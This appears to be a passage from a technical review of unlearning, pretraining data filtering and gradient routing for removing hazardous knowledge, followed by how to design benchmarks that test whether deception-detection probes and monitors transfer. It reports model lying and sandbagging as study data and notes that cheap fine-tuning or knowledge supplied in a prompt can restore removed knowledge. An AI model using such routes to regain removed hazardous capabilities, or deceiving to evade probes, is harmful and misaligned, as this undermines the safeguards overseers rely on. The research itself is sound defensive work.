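In the experiment by Kim and colleagues on omitted facts, which covers the first case, the model largely kept what the request left out. For the second case, they took five facts that the model had learned about each author and added five that it had never learned. After 60 steps of gradient ascent, the average probability of the correct answer was 0.292 for the known facts, almost the same as without the additions. For facts about other authors, it was 0.412 with the additions and 0.658 without them.

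Kim and colleagues explain this with an approximation. One small step of gradient ascent on a forget set F changes the loss on other data D by about

η·⟨g_F, g_D⟩

where η is the size of the step, and g_F and g_D are the directions in which the loss on F and D increases fastest. The product is large when the two directions are similar. It was much larger for the facts that the model had never learned than for those it had. The model has no specific memory of an unlearned fact to weaken, so training against it alters parameters that many other answers depend on.

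The extra damage looks smaller on ROUGE, which measures overlap in wording. The ROUGE score for other authors was 0.609 with the added facts and 0.640 without them. The model became much less confident in its correct answers, but its written answers changed only a little more.

As a remedy, Kim and colleagues propose building the forget set from the model's own answers. They prompt the model for information about a person, split the reply into single facts, and ask follow-up questions, such as when a book mentioned in the reply came out. Then they ask each resulting question several times and discard the facts for which the answers contradict each other.

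On TOFU with gradient ascent, this forget set reduced ROUGE to 0.374 on the forget questions and kept it at 0.847 on the retain questions. With a forget set made from simple free recall, the scores were 0.837 on the forget questions and 0.784 on the retain questions. But 54% of this forget set still concerned things that the model had not learned, compared with 91% for free recall. The model can also make up the same answer consistently, and the procedure can't find facts that the model has learned but doesn't output when prompted.

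A vague target also makes the result harder to judge. RWKU specifies what to forget only by a person's name, and Thaker and colleagues point out that the facts to forget and the neighbouring facts to keep may depend on each other. If forgetting an actor should make the model less sure who starred in a film, a lower score on questions about that film is partly a success, but the benchmark counts it as damage.

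### The case for invented facts

Despite their weaknesses, synthetic benchmarks allow experiments that would be impossible with real knowledge. Researchers control what the model is trained on, so they can change one condition at a time. Wu and colleagues could vary the wording of a fact, and Kim and colleagues could leave facts out of the forget set, only because they knew exactly which sentences the model had learned.

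Researchers can also retrain a model without the forget set and see how it answers. For the prompt about two authors, this reference model named one and was vague about the other, which showed that this was the right response. Without that comparison, a complete refusal might have looked like a success. Creating such a reference for a commercial model and a real person would require repeating the model's pretraining without any text that mentions that person.

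Invented people also have no privacy to protect, so researchers can publish the whole dataset and test any method of extracting it. A public benchmark of real private details would spread the information it was meant to protect. RWKU and the multimodal studies avoid this problem by using famous people. But celebrities appear in far more training text than the private individuals whom privacy requests are largely meant to protect, so these benchmarks may also misjudge how well unlearning removes a private individual's information.

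## Removing knowledge during training, from story corpora to larger models

Unlearning after training has to remove knowledge that is already spread through parameters the model needs for other things. Developers can instead intervene during training, either by confining the knowledge to parameters they later delete or by leaving the relevant text out of the training data. Both approaches normally require training a model from scratch, so researchers first tried the idea on small models and children's stories. They have since moved to web text and models of a few billion parameters.

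### Gradient routing

During training, a computer calculates a gradient for every parameter, which shows how changing that parameter would change the model's error. The parameters then move in the direction that reduces the error. In the method that Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced, the experimenter blocks some of these gradients, depending on the text. The method replaces each activation a in the chosen layers with

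m·a + (1 − m)·stop(a)

where stop(a) has the same value as a but lets no gradient through. The model's prediction stays the same whatever m is. If m is 1, the text trains the parameters behind that activation as usual, and if m is 0, it doesn't. Suppose a layer has two neurons, with masks of 0 and 1 for texts about forests. Both neurons help to predict the next word, but these texts train only the parameters behind the second. Deleting that neuron after training should then delete most of what the model learned from them.

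Cloud and colleagues first tested this on a model with 28 million parameters and a corpus based on TinyStories. The forget set was every story that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland, about 20% of the data. They added neurons to some layers and trained the model while routing selected tokens from these stories to the new neurons. They then deleted those neurons. A few steps of fine-tuning on the other stories repaired some of the damage from the deletion.

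When every forest story had a label, data filtering, which trains a new model without those stories, was the most robust method. Gradient routing did better than filtering when some of the labels were missing. A filter lets unlabelled forest stories through, and the model learns from them. With gradient routing, the model develops neurons for forests in a region that is later deleted. Cloud and colleagues suggest that these neurons also help to predict the unlabelled stories, which leaves less error for the rest of the network to learn from. They call this absorption. Gradient routing also worsened performance on the other stories, and routing more text worsened it further.

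The larger test used real text and a 0.7-billion-parameter model. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. After deleting those neurons, they fine-tuned the model on general web text for 32 steps, then retrained it for 20 steps on two documents from the WMDP biology forget set. The table shows how far the loss remained above its original value.

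| Text | After deletion | After repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology documents | +1.687 | +0.182 |
| The same, not counting the 20 tokens | +1.638 | +0.171 |
| General web text | +1.939 | +0.032 |

A rise of 0.182 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability about 17% lower than before. For general text, the difference was about 3%. The second row shows that the effect extended beyond the 20 routed tokens, as absorption would predict.

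But deletion alone hurt performance on general text more than on virology. The selective effect appeared only after the repair, which used general text and so would help general text most no matter which neurons were missing. Deleting 80 arbitrary neurons per layer from a model and then putting it through the same steps would show how much of the gap comes from routing.

### Selective Gradient Masking

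Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, changed where the mask applies. Blocking the gradient at an activation also cuts off the signal to earlier layers, which disturbs what the rest of the network learns. It still allows the text to change the parameters that carry the neurons' outputs back to the residual stream. Selective Gradient Masking computes all the gradients normally and then sets some of them to zero just before the update. It reserves a few attention heads and neurons in every layer for the unwanted knowledge, and treats text according to its label:

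| Label | Reserved parameters during prediction | Parameters that the text updates |
|---|---|---|
| Forget | Active | Reserved only |
| Retain | Set to zero | All others |
| None | Active | All |

The second row trains the model to manage without the reserved parameters, which the developer sets to zero permanently at the end.

In the first test, Shilov and colleagues tried to remove Spanish from a 64M-parameter model trained on TinyStories in English and in a Spanish machine translation. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 neurons per layer for Spanish. To imitate a poor classifier, they left some of the Spanish stories unlabelled. At every error rate above zero, their method removed more Spanish than either filtering or original gradient routing. It left the model better at English than original gradient routing did, but worse than filtering did. With 1% of the Spanish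 unlabelled, the model finished training about as good at English as the filtered model was after 80% of its training.

The second test used English Wikipedia and a model with 254 million parameters. Wikipedia's own classifier supplied the labels, and articles about biology made up 3.7% of the text. Shilov and colleagues compared their method with a weak filter, which removed only those articles, and a strict one, which also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. At any given level of general knowledge, their method left less biology knowledge in the model than either filter did. It also preserved more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter, but less than the weak one. Many articles outside the biology category presumably mention biology, so this is a realistic test of imperfect labels.

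Removing the knowledge slowed the model's learning of everything else. Shilov and colleagues measure the slowdown as the extra compute needed to reach the same loss on general topics, which they report as 5% in one place and 6% in another.

Shilov and colleagues also fine-tuned the Wikipedia models on an equal mix of biology and other text until the models matched an ordinary model on biology. This took 92 million biology tokens with their method or the strict filter, 85 million with the weak filter, and 13 million after unlearning with RMU. Part of the resistance to relearning may come from general damage, though. When they compared their model with a weakly filtered one whose training they had stopped early, so that both were equally good at other subjects, the two recovered biology at the same rate in the later stages.

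#### How much leaks into the other parameters

Shilov and colleagues define leakage as the share of the unlabelled forget text that the remaining parameters have in effect learned from. To measure it, they first trained ordinary models on English plus varying amounts of Spanish, which showed how much Spanish text produces a given loss. In one run of their method, 144 million Spanish tokens had no label. After deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was

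965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007

Leakage is 1 by definition with filtering, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses. In the 64M model, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when up to 40% of the Spanish text was unlabelled. Smaller models, down to 8M, leaked more at every labelling error rate.

This trend with size is one of the main reasons for optimism about the method, but it comes only from the bilingual stories, because the Wikipedia experiment used a single model size. The tests with deliberately missing labels also used only those stories. English and Spanish have largely separate vocabularies, which should make them much easier to keep apart than biology and medicine.

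The leakage figures may also be too low. After deletion, a model can give Spanish tokens almost no probability, which raises the loss even if the remaining parameters still contain some knowledge of Spanish. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this elsewhere by training an adjustment to the logits, but not when they measured leakage.

### Filtering documents and filtering tokens

Data filtering is simpler, and developers of commercial models already use it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a pipeline for keeping knowledge about biological threats out of a model. The pipeline uses a list of terms to select suspicious documents, which a classifier then reviews. Shilov and colleagues report that this classifier caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant, so the filter removed more than 8% of the training data.

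Filtering whole documents is coarse, because an article about a hydroponic farm may have one sentence on salmonella. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered only the relevant tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and wanted the model to keep its knowledge of biology. They tried two versions. In loss masking, the model reads the medical tokens but doesn't learn to predict them. In removal, a placeholder also replaces each medical token, so the model never sees it.

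They needed labels for individual tokens and got them from a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of about 600 medical latents, or if it was next to a medical token and activated one of those latents. Running the autoencoder on the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so they ran it on a sample and trained a much smaller classifier to predict the labels.

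#### Effective compute slowdown

To compare filters across model sizes, Rathi and Radford asked how much compute the filtering had in effect wasted on the unwanted subject. The effective compute slowdown is

slowdown = C / C₀

where C is the compute used to train the filtered model, and C₀ is the compute with which an unfiltered model would reach the same loss on medical text. Suppose unfiltered models have a medical loss of 4.00 after 1 unit of compute and 3.00 after 100 units. Rathi and Radford draw a straight line between such points on logarithmic scales, so halfway along it lies a loss of about 3.46 at 10 units. If a filtered model trained with 100 units has a loss of 3.46, its slowdown is 100 / 10 = 10.

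The models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and were trained on educational web pages, with more data for the larger models. The slowdown grew with model size for every type of filter. At 1.8 billion parameters, it was over 7,000-fold for token removal and about 30-fold for document filtering.

The first figure, a 7,000-fold slowdown, seems to come from extending the line beyond the measured points. If data grew in proportion to parameters, as it usually does in this kind of series, the largest model used about 870 times as much compute as the smallest. A 7,000-fold slowdown would then correspond to an unfiltered model smaller than any in the series. The figure is therefore better evidence of a very large effect than of its exact size.

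Tests of medical knowledge support the claim that filtering has a large effect. After training on multiple-choice questions, the filtered 1.8B models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Their answers to ordinary health questions were also much worse, and one answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Token filtering slightly lowered scores on biology questions and had no visible effect on scores in other sciences or the humanities. In a comparison of 521M models filtered at different thresholds, token filtering did less harm to biology than document filtering for the same loss of medical knowledge.

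When Rathi and Radford flipped labels at random, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. They could compensate for a weak classifier by setting it to remove more text, but this also made the models worse at everything else.

### Larger models and other data

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) studied whether routing can work as well as filtering when larger models are trained on real text. They gave the model a small separate module for each sensitive subject and trained that module mainly on its own subject. Deleting different modules gives several versions of the model from one training run. Their compute ratio is the inverse of the slowdown, so 0.5 means the model does as well on a subject as an ordinary model halfway through training.

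The first test trained a 26M-parameter model on SimpleStories and removed story topics such as alien encounters. Even perfect filtering left an average compute ratio of 0.78 on the removed topics, a slowdown of only about 1.3 times. Children's stories use mostly the same language whatever the topic, so a model can learn nearly everything about one topic from the others. Tests on stories can therefore show that routing approximates filtering, but not how much either method would remove from a model trained on specialised text.

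They then trained 800M-parameter models on web text, code and scientific papers, with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp as the subjects to remove. When half of the data had no labels, the compute ratio on removed subjects was 0.60 with routing and 0.85 with filtering. Routing's advantage over filtering when labels are missing, which Cloud and colleagues had found on stories, therefore also exists on real text.

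In models from 50M to 5B parameters, with full labels, routing performed similarly to filtering at every size, and both removed relatively more knowledge in larger models. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn general language patterns, which they can pick up from any text, while larger models learn more subject-specific knowledge. If so, results from small models understate how well filtering can work. But Roland and colleagues trained only one model of each type at 2B and 5B, and the 5B model's result on the subject it was meant to keep did not fit the pattern of the others.

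In all these series, the amount of training data grew along with the model. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, held it constant. They trained models from 8M to 3B parameters on 315 billion tokens of protein sequences, with and without viral proteins. In one test, the models predicted the effects of mutations and were scored on how well their rankings agreed with laboratory results. From the smallest model to the largest, the score for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but by only 0.071 with it. For other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 either way. Size alone can therefore make filtering more effective, at least for proteins. The effect varied widely between virus families. Retroviruses accounted for most of the damage, while the scores for influenza's family hardly changed.

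### Models that have already been trained

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, applied routing to finished models of up to 32 billion parameters, but to prevent unwanted behaviour rather than remove knowledge. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tried to move hazardous knowledge in finished mixture-of-experts models into newly added feed-forward networks (experts). They trained only the new experts on hazardous text and trained the original experts on general text. They then deleted the new experts and used RMU to remove any hazardous knowledge that remained.

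In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, deletion lowered accuracy on WMDP's biology questions by 48.4 percentage points and changed the score on a general knowledge test by less than 3 points. Ordinary fine-tuning on 250 million tokens then raised accuracy on the biology questions from 32.4% to 42.8%. The same fine-tuning raised it from 44.1% to 78.3% in the model unlearned with RMU alone, close to the original model's 83.2%.

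This comparison probably doesn't show what would happen after a public release. In Jin and colleagues' procedure, the developer puts the removable experts back before fine-tuning, so that they can absorb whatever hazardous knowledge returns, and deletes them again afterwards. Someone who downloads the public model doesn't have those experts, so any knowledge they add by fine-tuning stays in the model.

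### Extrapolating to frontier models

Three groups, studying different subjects with different measures, found that filtering has a larger relative effect in larger models, so the direction of that trend is fairly well supported. There is less evidence for routing, because the only series on real text uses single runs and ends at 5B, and the trend in leakage ends at 64M.

A growing relative effect also doesn't mean that larger filtered models know less. Suppose a frontier model uses 100,000 times as much compute as Rathi and Radford's largest model, which has 1.8B parameters. With a 7,000-fold slowdown, it would know as much medicine as an unfiltered model trained with 14 times the compute of that 1.8B model. The slowdown would have to grow as fast as compute to keep the model's medical knowledge from increasing. Nothing in these studies suggests that it does, since filtered models still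 improved on the removed subject as they grew. For a dangerous capability, how capable the model is matters more than how it compares with an unfiltered model.

Several conditions would also change at the frontier, including the amount of data. If 0.1% of a corpus of 10 trillion tokens is hazardous, a filter that catches 99% of it still leaves 100 million hazardous tokens. Shilov and colleagues cite data-poisoning research in which the number of harmful examples needed to influence a model stayed about the same as models grew. If the same is true here, a classifier with a fixed error rate would offer less protection as the corpus grows. Absorption might help, if it works as well at that scale as it did at 800M.

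A larger model may also learn more from indirect mentions. GPT-2's training data was meant to be English, but the model picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in English documents. Rathi and Radford point out that their classifier looks for tokens about a subject, which are not always the tokens that teach a model to apply it. They warn that the trend could reverse if very capable models can learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses. Hazardous biology also depends heavily on ordinary biology, which developers want to keep.

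Later fine-tuning is already a serious weakness if the developer releases the model's parameters, because it can restore the removed knowledge. The largest filtered model in *Deep Ignorance*, with 6.9 billion parameters, needed up to 305 million tokens of fine-tuning to recover. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that this would cost less than $100, given a suitable dataset. Restoring their 3B protein model to full performance cost $47–79. The cost rose with model size, but it would have to rise enormously to deter a well-funded group. Roland and colleagues add that nobody knows how a developer's own later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, affects the separation between modules.

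Finally, a user can supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* were vulnerable to this, and Shilov and colleagues expect the same of theirs. Larger models generally make better use of information in a prompt, and many can now search the web for what they lack. The loss measurements behind these trends were taken without such help, so they can't show whether the protection still works when a model has it.

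## How varied a benchmark must be to test transfer

Many of the failures in earlier sections appeared only when researchers changed something the original test had kept constant, such as the language of a phrase or the style of a reply. A benchmark for transfer therefore needs examples from different sources, where a source is a set of examples with a common origin, such as one template, one prompt for generating text, or one collection of documents. More examples from the same source make the score for that source more precise, but add almost no information about how a method will do on another source. Similarly, unlearning on WMDP worked about as well with a random twentieth of the forget set as with all of it.

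### The spread between sources

Differences between sources can be much larger than the error within each. When Kumar tested the 27B model's probes on kinds of deception they had not seen in training, the six AUROCs had a mean of 0.42 and a standard deviation, s, of 0.22. Each test set contained 200 honest and 200 deceptive replies. For a probe that is guessing, the standard error of an AUROC measured on h honest and d deceptive examples is

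√[(h + d + 1) / (12·h·d)]

which is about 0.03 here. Independent errors add as squares, so even infinitely large test sets would have reduced s only from 0.220 to about 0.218.

If the scores on n independent test sets have standard deviation s, the 95% confidence interval for their average extends on either side of the mean by

t·s / √n

where t is a multiplier that allows for having estimated s from only n scores. The table uses s = 0.22.

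| Number of test sets | t | Half-width of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 2.57 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.16 |
| 22 | 2.08 | 0.10 |
| 77 | 1.99 | 0.05 |

Three test sets is a realistic number, but it is nearly useless for estimating the average AUROC, because the resulting interval can cover much of the possible range from 0 to 1. Yoo and Skapars's role-play probe scored 0.706 on insider trading reports, 0.606 on sandbagging and 0.874 on another insider trading dataset. The mean is 0.73 and the half-width is 0.34, so the interval includes both guessing (0.5) and perfect detection (1). The three targets are also not fully independent, since two of them are about insider trading.

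The calculation is crude even for Kumar's results. The six AUROCs are not independent, because they come from only three datasets, each of which appears in four of the six combinations. The formula also assumes that scores follow a normal distribution, which has no upper or lower limit, whereas AUROC must lie between 0 and 1. Researchers also choose datasets because they are available or interesting, so a confidence interval may not cover the data sources that matter in practice.

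A mean can also hide a complete failure. Moustafa and colleagues trained a logistic regression probe that, at the deeper of two layers, scored 0.84, 0.56, 0.31 and 0.13 on four datasets. At the default threshold, the probe caught 99% of the lies in the first dataset and practically none in the last, yet its mean score of 0.46 suggests that it was guessing on all four. A high mean can mislead too. Nine scores of 0.95 and one of 0.15 average 0.87, which looks respectable unless the tenth source is the important one.

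If a method fails on a fraction f of all sources, the chance that a benchmark of n randomly chosen sources will miss all of those failures is (1 − f)ⁿ. With f = 10%, this chance is 73% for three sources and 35% for ten, and it takes 29 sources to bring it below 5%. A benchmark should report its worst score as well as its mean.

Nobody appears to have established how many datasets are enough. To get a number from these formulas, researchers must first decide how precise an estimate they need, or how rare a failure they want to find. They also need s, which is uncertain when it comes from a handful of scores. If Kumar's six results were independent and normally distributed, the true spread could be as low as 0.14 or more than twice the measured 0.22.

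### What to vary

The studies in this report suggest seven factors to vary: model size, model family, the origin of the knowledge or behaviour, the author of the text, its domain, its style and its length. These factors often change together, but each can affect a result on its own.

Researchers often compare a small model from one family with a large one from another, which makes the effects of size and family hard to separate. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) holds size constant by using two models with about 32 billion parameters each. It trains probes to distinguish valid from specious methodology in one domain and tests them in another. For the same pair of domains, the AUROC was 0.83 in OLMo 3.1 and 0.58 in Qwen. Testing only OLMo would have suggested that the probe transferred fairly well.

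A benchmark needs to compare different origins of a fact or behaviour separately, because different training can produce the same outward result. A model may know a fact from pretraining or from recent fine-tuning, and it may lie because of an instruction, an incentive or its training. A human, another model or the model under study may have written the text. Changing the author usually changes the style and length too, so a fair comparison would have all three answer the same questions in the same format and at similar length.

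A test that changes only the domain can be easy, as in *Rift*, where the subjects shared a template. *Rift* proposes a stricter test that trains on one format of deception and tests on another. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, a second set of probes, which dealt with numbers, mostly failed to transfer between domains. The exceptions involved distinctive digit formatting, a feature of style.

Length matters partly because a longer text gives a detector more chances to be wrong, as with the probes for Gemini. A probe's performance can also depend on what the model has done since reading the text. *Trust, but Don't Verify* reports that the methodology probe's AUROC across domains fell from 0.83 to 0.64 in Qwen and from 0.92 to 0.71 in OLMo when the activations were read after the model had finished reasoning. A benchmark of short prompts with immediate answers would not have shown this drop.

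### Crossed designs

Varying one factor at a time does not show how the factors interact, so researchers can use a crossed design, which tests every combination, such as each of two model sizes with each of two training datasets. Joshi and colleagues make the same point about learning concepts from activations. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no analysis can separate them, so researchers have to find or create cases in which only one changes.

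Kumar's results on the four styles left out of probe training show why the fourth combination matters. The table gives mean AUROCs.

| Probe's training data | 4B model | 27B model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added styles | 0.778 | 0.485 | −0.293 |
| Four added styles | 0.979 | 0.983 | +0.004 |

The effect of model size disappears when the training data is more varied. A researcher who saw only the first row would conclude that deception is harder to detect in the larger model. Averaging the two rows would give an effect of −0.14, which is wrong for both. The useful quantity is the interaction, the difference between the size effects in the two rows, which is about 0.30.

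A crossed design isolates its factors only if everything else stays the same, but most of the 27B model's recovery coincided with a change of layer. Layer should have been a third factor. The design still needs a test of a style-trained probe at the 27B model's original layer.

The number of combinations doubles with each two-option factor, so seven factors give 2⁷ = 128. Statisticians can estimate the separate effects of seven factors from as few as eight well-chosen combinations, but only by assuming that the factors do not interact. A more sensible approach is to test every combination of the two or three factors that seem most likely to interact, such as size and training data, and hold the others constant.

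### Leaving out one source at a time

Researchers often test a probe by splitting its examples at random, which puts every source in both the training and the test set. In leave-one-source-out testing, they train on all sources but one, test on the one they left out, and repeat until each source has been left out once. With six sources, this gives six scores, each for a source that was not in the probe's training data. Al Zami and colleagues used this design when they trained on five deception datasets and tested on the sixth.

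Holding out a source tests transfer only if that source differs enough from the ones used for training. DolusChat's fabrications, omissions and exaggerations have much the same format, so training a probe on two of them also exposes it to the format of the third. All three should be held out together. Researchers also have to choose the layer, threshold and any other settings without using the held-out source. Otherwise the score will be too high, as it was when Yoo and Skapars deliberately used labels from the target dataset to find an upper bound.

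A hidden test set may still come from the same source as the public data. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) has a private test set so that researchers can't tune their methods to it. For indirect object identification, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) filled the private set with names and objects that do not occur in the public one. A method that has memorised particular names would fail, but one that depends on the sentence template could still pass.

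### What four suites cover

MIB has two tracks. One tests methods for finding circuits, and the other tests methods for locating a single variable, such as whether to carry the one when adding. Both use four tasks: identifying indirect objects, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. Mueller and colleagues chose the first two because researchers had studied them extensively. They chose two others that researchers had not studied extensively because repeated work on the same tasks can lead to progress that holds only for those tasks.

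The circuit track scores a circuit by the share of the full model's behaviour that it recovers,

f = [m(circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(model) − m(nothing)]

where m is a difference in logits and "nothing" is the model with every component ablated. One of the track's measures averages the distance between f and 1 over many circuit sizes, so 0 is best. Testing each connection directly by activation patching scored 0.02 in GPT-2 Small, better than any other method. In Qwen2.5 0.5B, on the same task, it scored 0.49, while the best method scored 0.01 and random circuits 0.72. Mueller and colleagues suggest that using fewer examples, because the method is so slow, may have contributed. Even so, a comparison on GPT-2 Small alone would have recommended a method that did badly on the next model.

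MIB compares few methods on every model and task. Its circuit results cover 11 of the 20 possible combinations of four language models and five question sets, counting easy and hard science questions as separate sets. GPT-2 Small can't do most of the tasks, and Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 split numbers into digits, which rules out the arithmetic test for those models. Exact patching also takes too long on larger models. Each model comes from a different family, so MIB's results can't separate the effect of size from the effect of family.

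*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) varies the autoencoder much more than the model. Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, with seven designs, three dictionary sizes and a wide range of sparsity. They found that a hierarchical design called Matryoshka had an advantage at removing spurious correlations in Gemma, but not in Pythia. They attribute this to the smaller model representing concepts such as professions less robustly. That may be right, but the models also come from different families, so the result does not isolate the effect of size. They also evaluated existing SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, which allows a comparison within one family. These comparisons still call for caution, because Chanin's audit found that some of the suite's scores are unreliable even for a single model.

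Liars' Bench varies why a model lies and what the lie is about. In one dataset, the model follows an instruction to convince the user of something false about itself, such as that it is human. Another uses models that researchers fine-tuned to know the user's gender and keep it secret. A third asks questions about biology and computer security in a harmful context, where the model may give a wrong answer although it knows the right one. The subject of the lie and the format of the conversation therefore change along with the reason for lying. The models wrote all the replies, so the benchmark does not test how well probes detect the same lie when the model did not write it.

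*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) brings together nine unlearning methods and 16 measures for TOFU, MUSE and WMDP. It includes models from the Llama, Phi and Zephyr families and adds three stress tests: retraining the model, rounding its parameters, and probing its activations. The suite covers both injected knowledge (TOFU and MUSE) and pretrained knowledge (WMDP). But the benchmarks also differ in subject, text and test, so a different score on WMDP may not be due to the origin of the knowledge.

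Dorna and colleagues also tested the measures themselves. They trained 30 models that had the target knowledge and 30 that did not, and varied the format of the training data, for example by using questions and answers or biographies. The ROUGE score distinguished the two groups with an AUROC of 0.79. This is a good use of varied training data, but all the models were versions of Llama 3.2 1B trained for a single TOFU task. A measure that does well on these models could still be misleading for a larger model or for knowledge from pretraining.

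| Suite | Models | Main factors varied | Factors that change together |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIB | 117M to 8B | Method, task, model | Size and family |
| SAEBench | 160M to 9B | SAE design, dictionary size, sparsity | Size and family, except within Gemma 2 |
| Liars' Bench | 24B to 72B | Reason for the lie, subject of the lie | Reason, subject and format |
| OpenUnlearning | Llama, Phi, Zephyr | Method, measure, origin of knowledge | Origin, subject and text |

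None of the four suites tests a wide range of model sizes from one family on text by different authors. None compares the same facts learned in pretraining and in fine-tuning across several model sizes. None varies style and length separately while keeping content constant. These gaps limit what a high score can show about transfer, though they are not serious faults in suites built mainly to compare methods.

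### Broad suites or tests for one use

Researchers could fill these gaps with broader suites, or they could test each method directly on the model and text it is meant for. Broad suites make results comparable and can reveal unexpected failures, but they take a long time to run. Karvonen and colleagues aimed for an evaluation time of one to two hours per SAE, so 200 SAEs would take 200 to 400 hours, and adding another model would take longer. To keep evaluation manageable, designers choose small models and short tasks that a program can score, so a broad suite may still leave out the conditions of actual use.

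The case for direct tests is that a company deciding whether to switch on a monitor needs to know how the monitor performs on the company's own traffic, which an average over other people's datasets doesn't show. Advocates of the pragmatic view of interpretability tend to favour direct tests. But these tests can take more work than they appear to. If one conversation in 10,000 contains the behaviour of interest, finding 100 examples means checking about a million conversations. Searching with an existing probe would take less work, but it would leave out the cases that the probe misses. The results also go out of date when the model or its users change.

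A direct test of unlearning has to cover more than the model. Xu and colleagues point out that deleted information may survive in a search index, a cache or an agent's memory, and return to the model from there. By their standard, a system passes only if the remaining influence is low enough on every route by which the information could return, under every type of access or attack, and at every time tested. Testing five routes, four types of access or attack and three dates takes 60 tests, plus checks that the system still works. A system that fails any of the 60 fails overall, even if its average result is good.

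Joshi and colleagues would reduce testing by stating the conditions under which a result should transfer. Where a mathematical guarantee applies, it holds regardless of model size or the amount of data, which no set of benchmark scores can ensure. But its assumptions must be true of the deployed model, and checking them also requires experiments.

A claim about language models in general needs data from many sources, but a decision about one product needs test cases from that product, even if the method has done well elsewhere. A small crossed experiment can lower the cost of testing on the product directly. If style changes a probe's score and domain does not, the company can spend its limited labelling budget on conversations in different styles.
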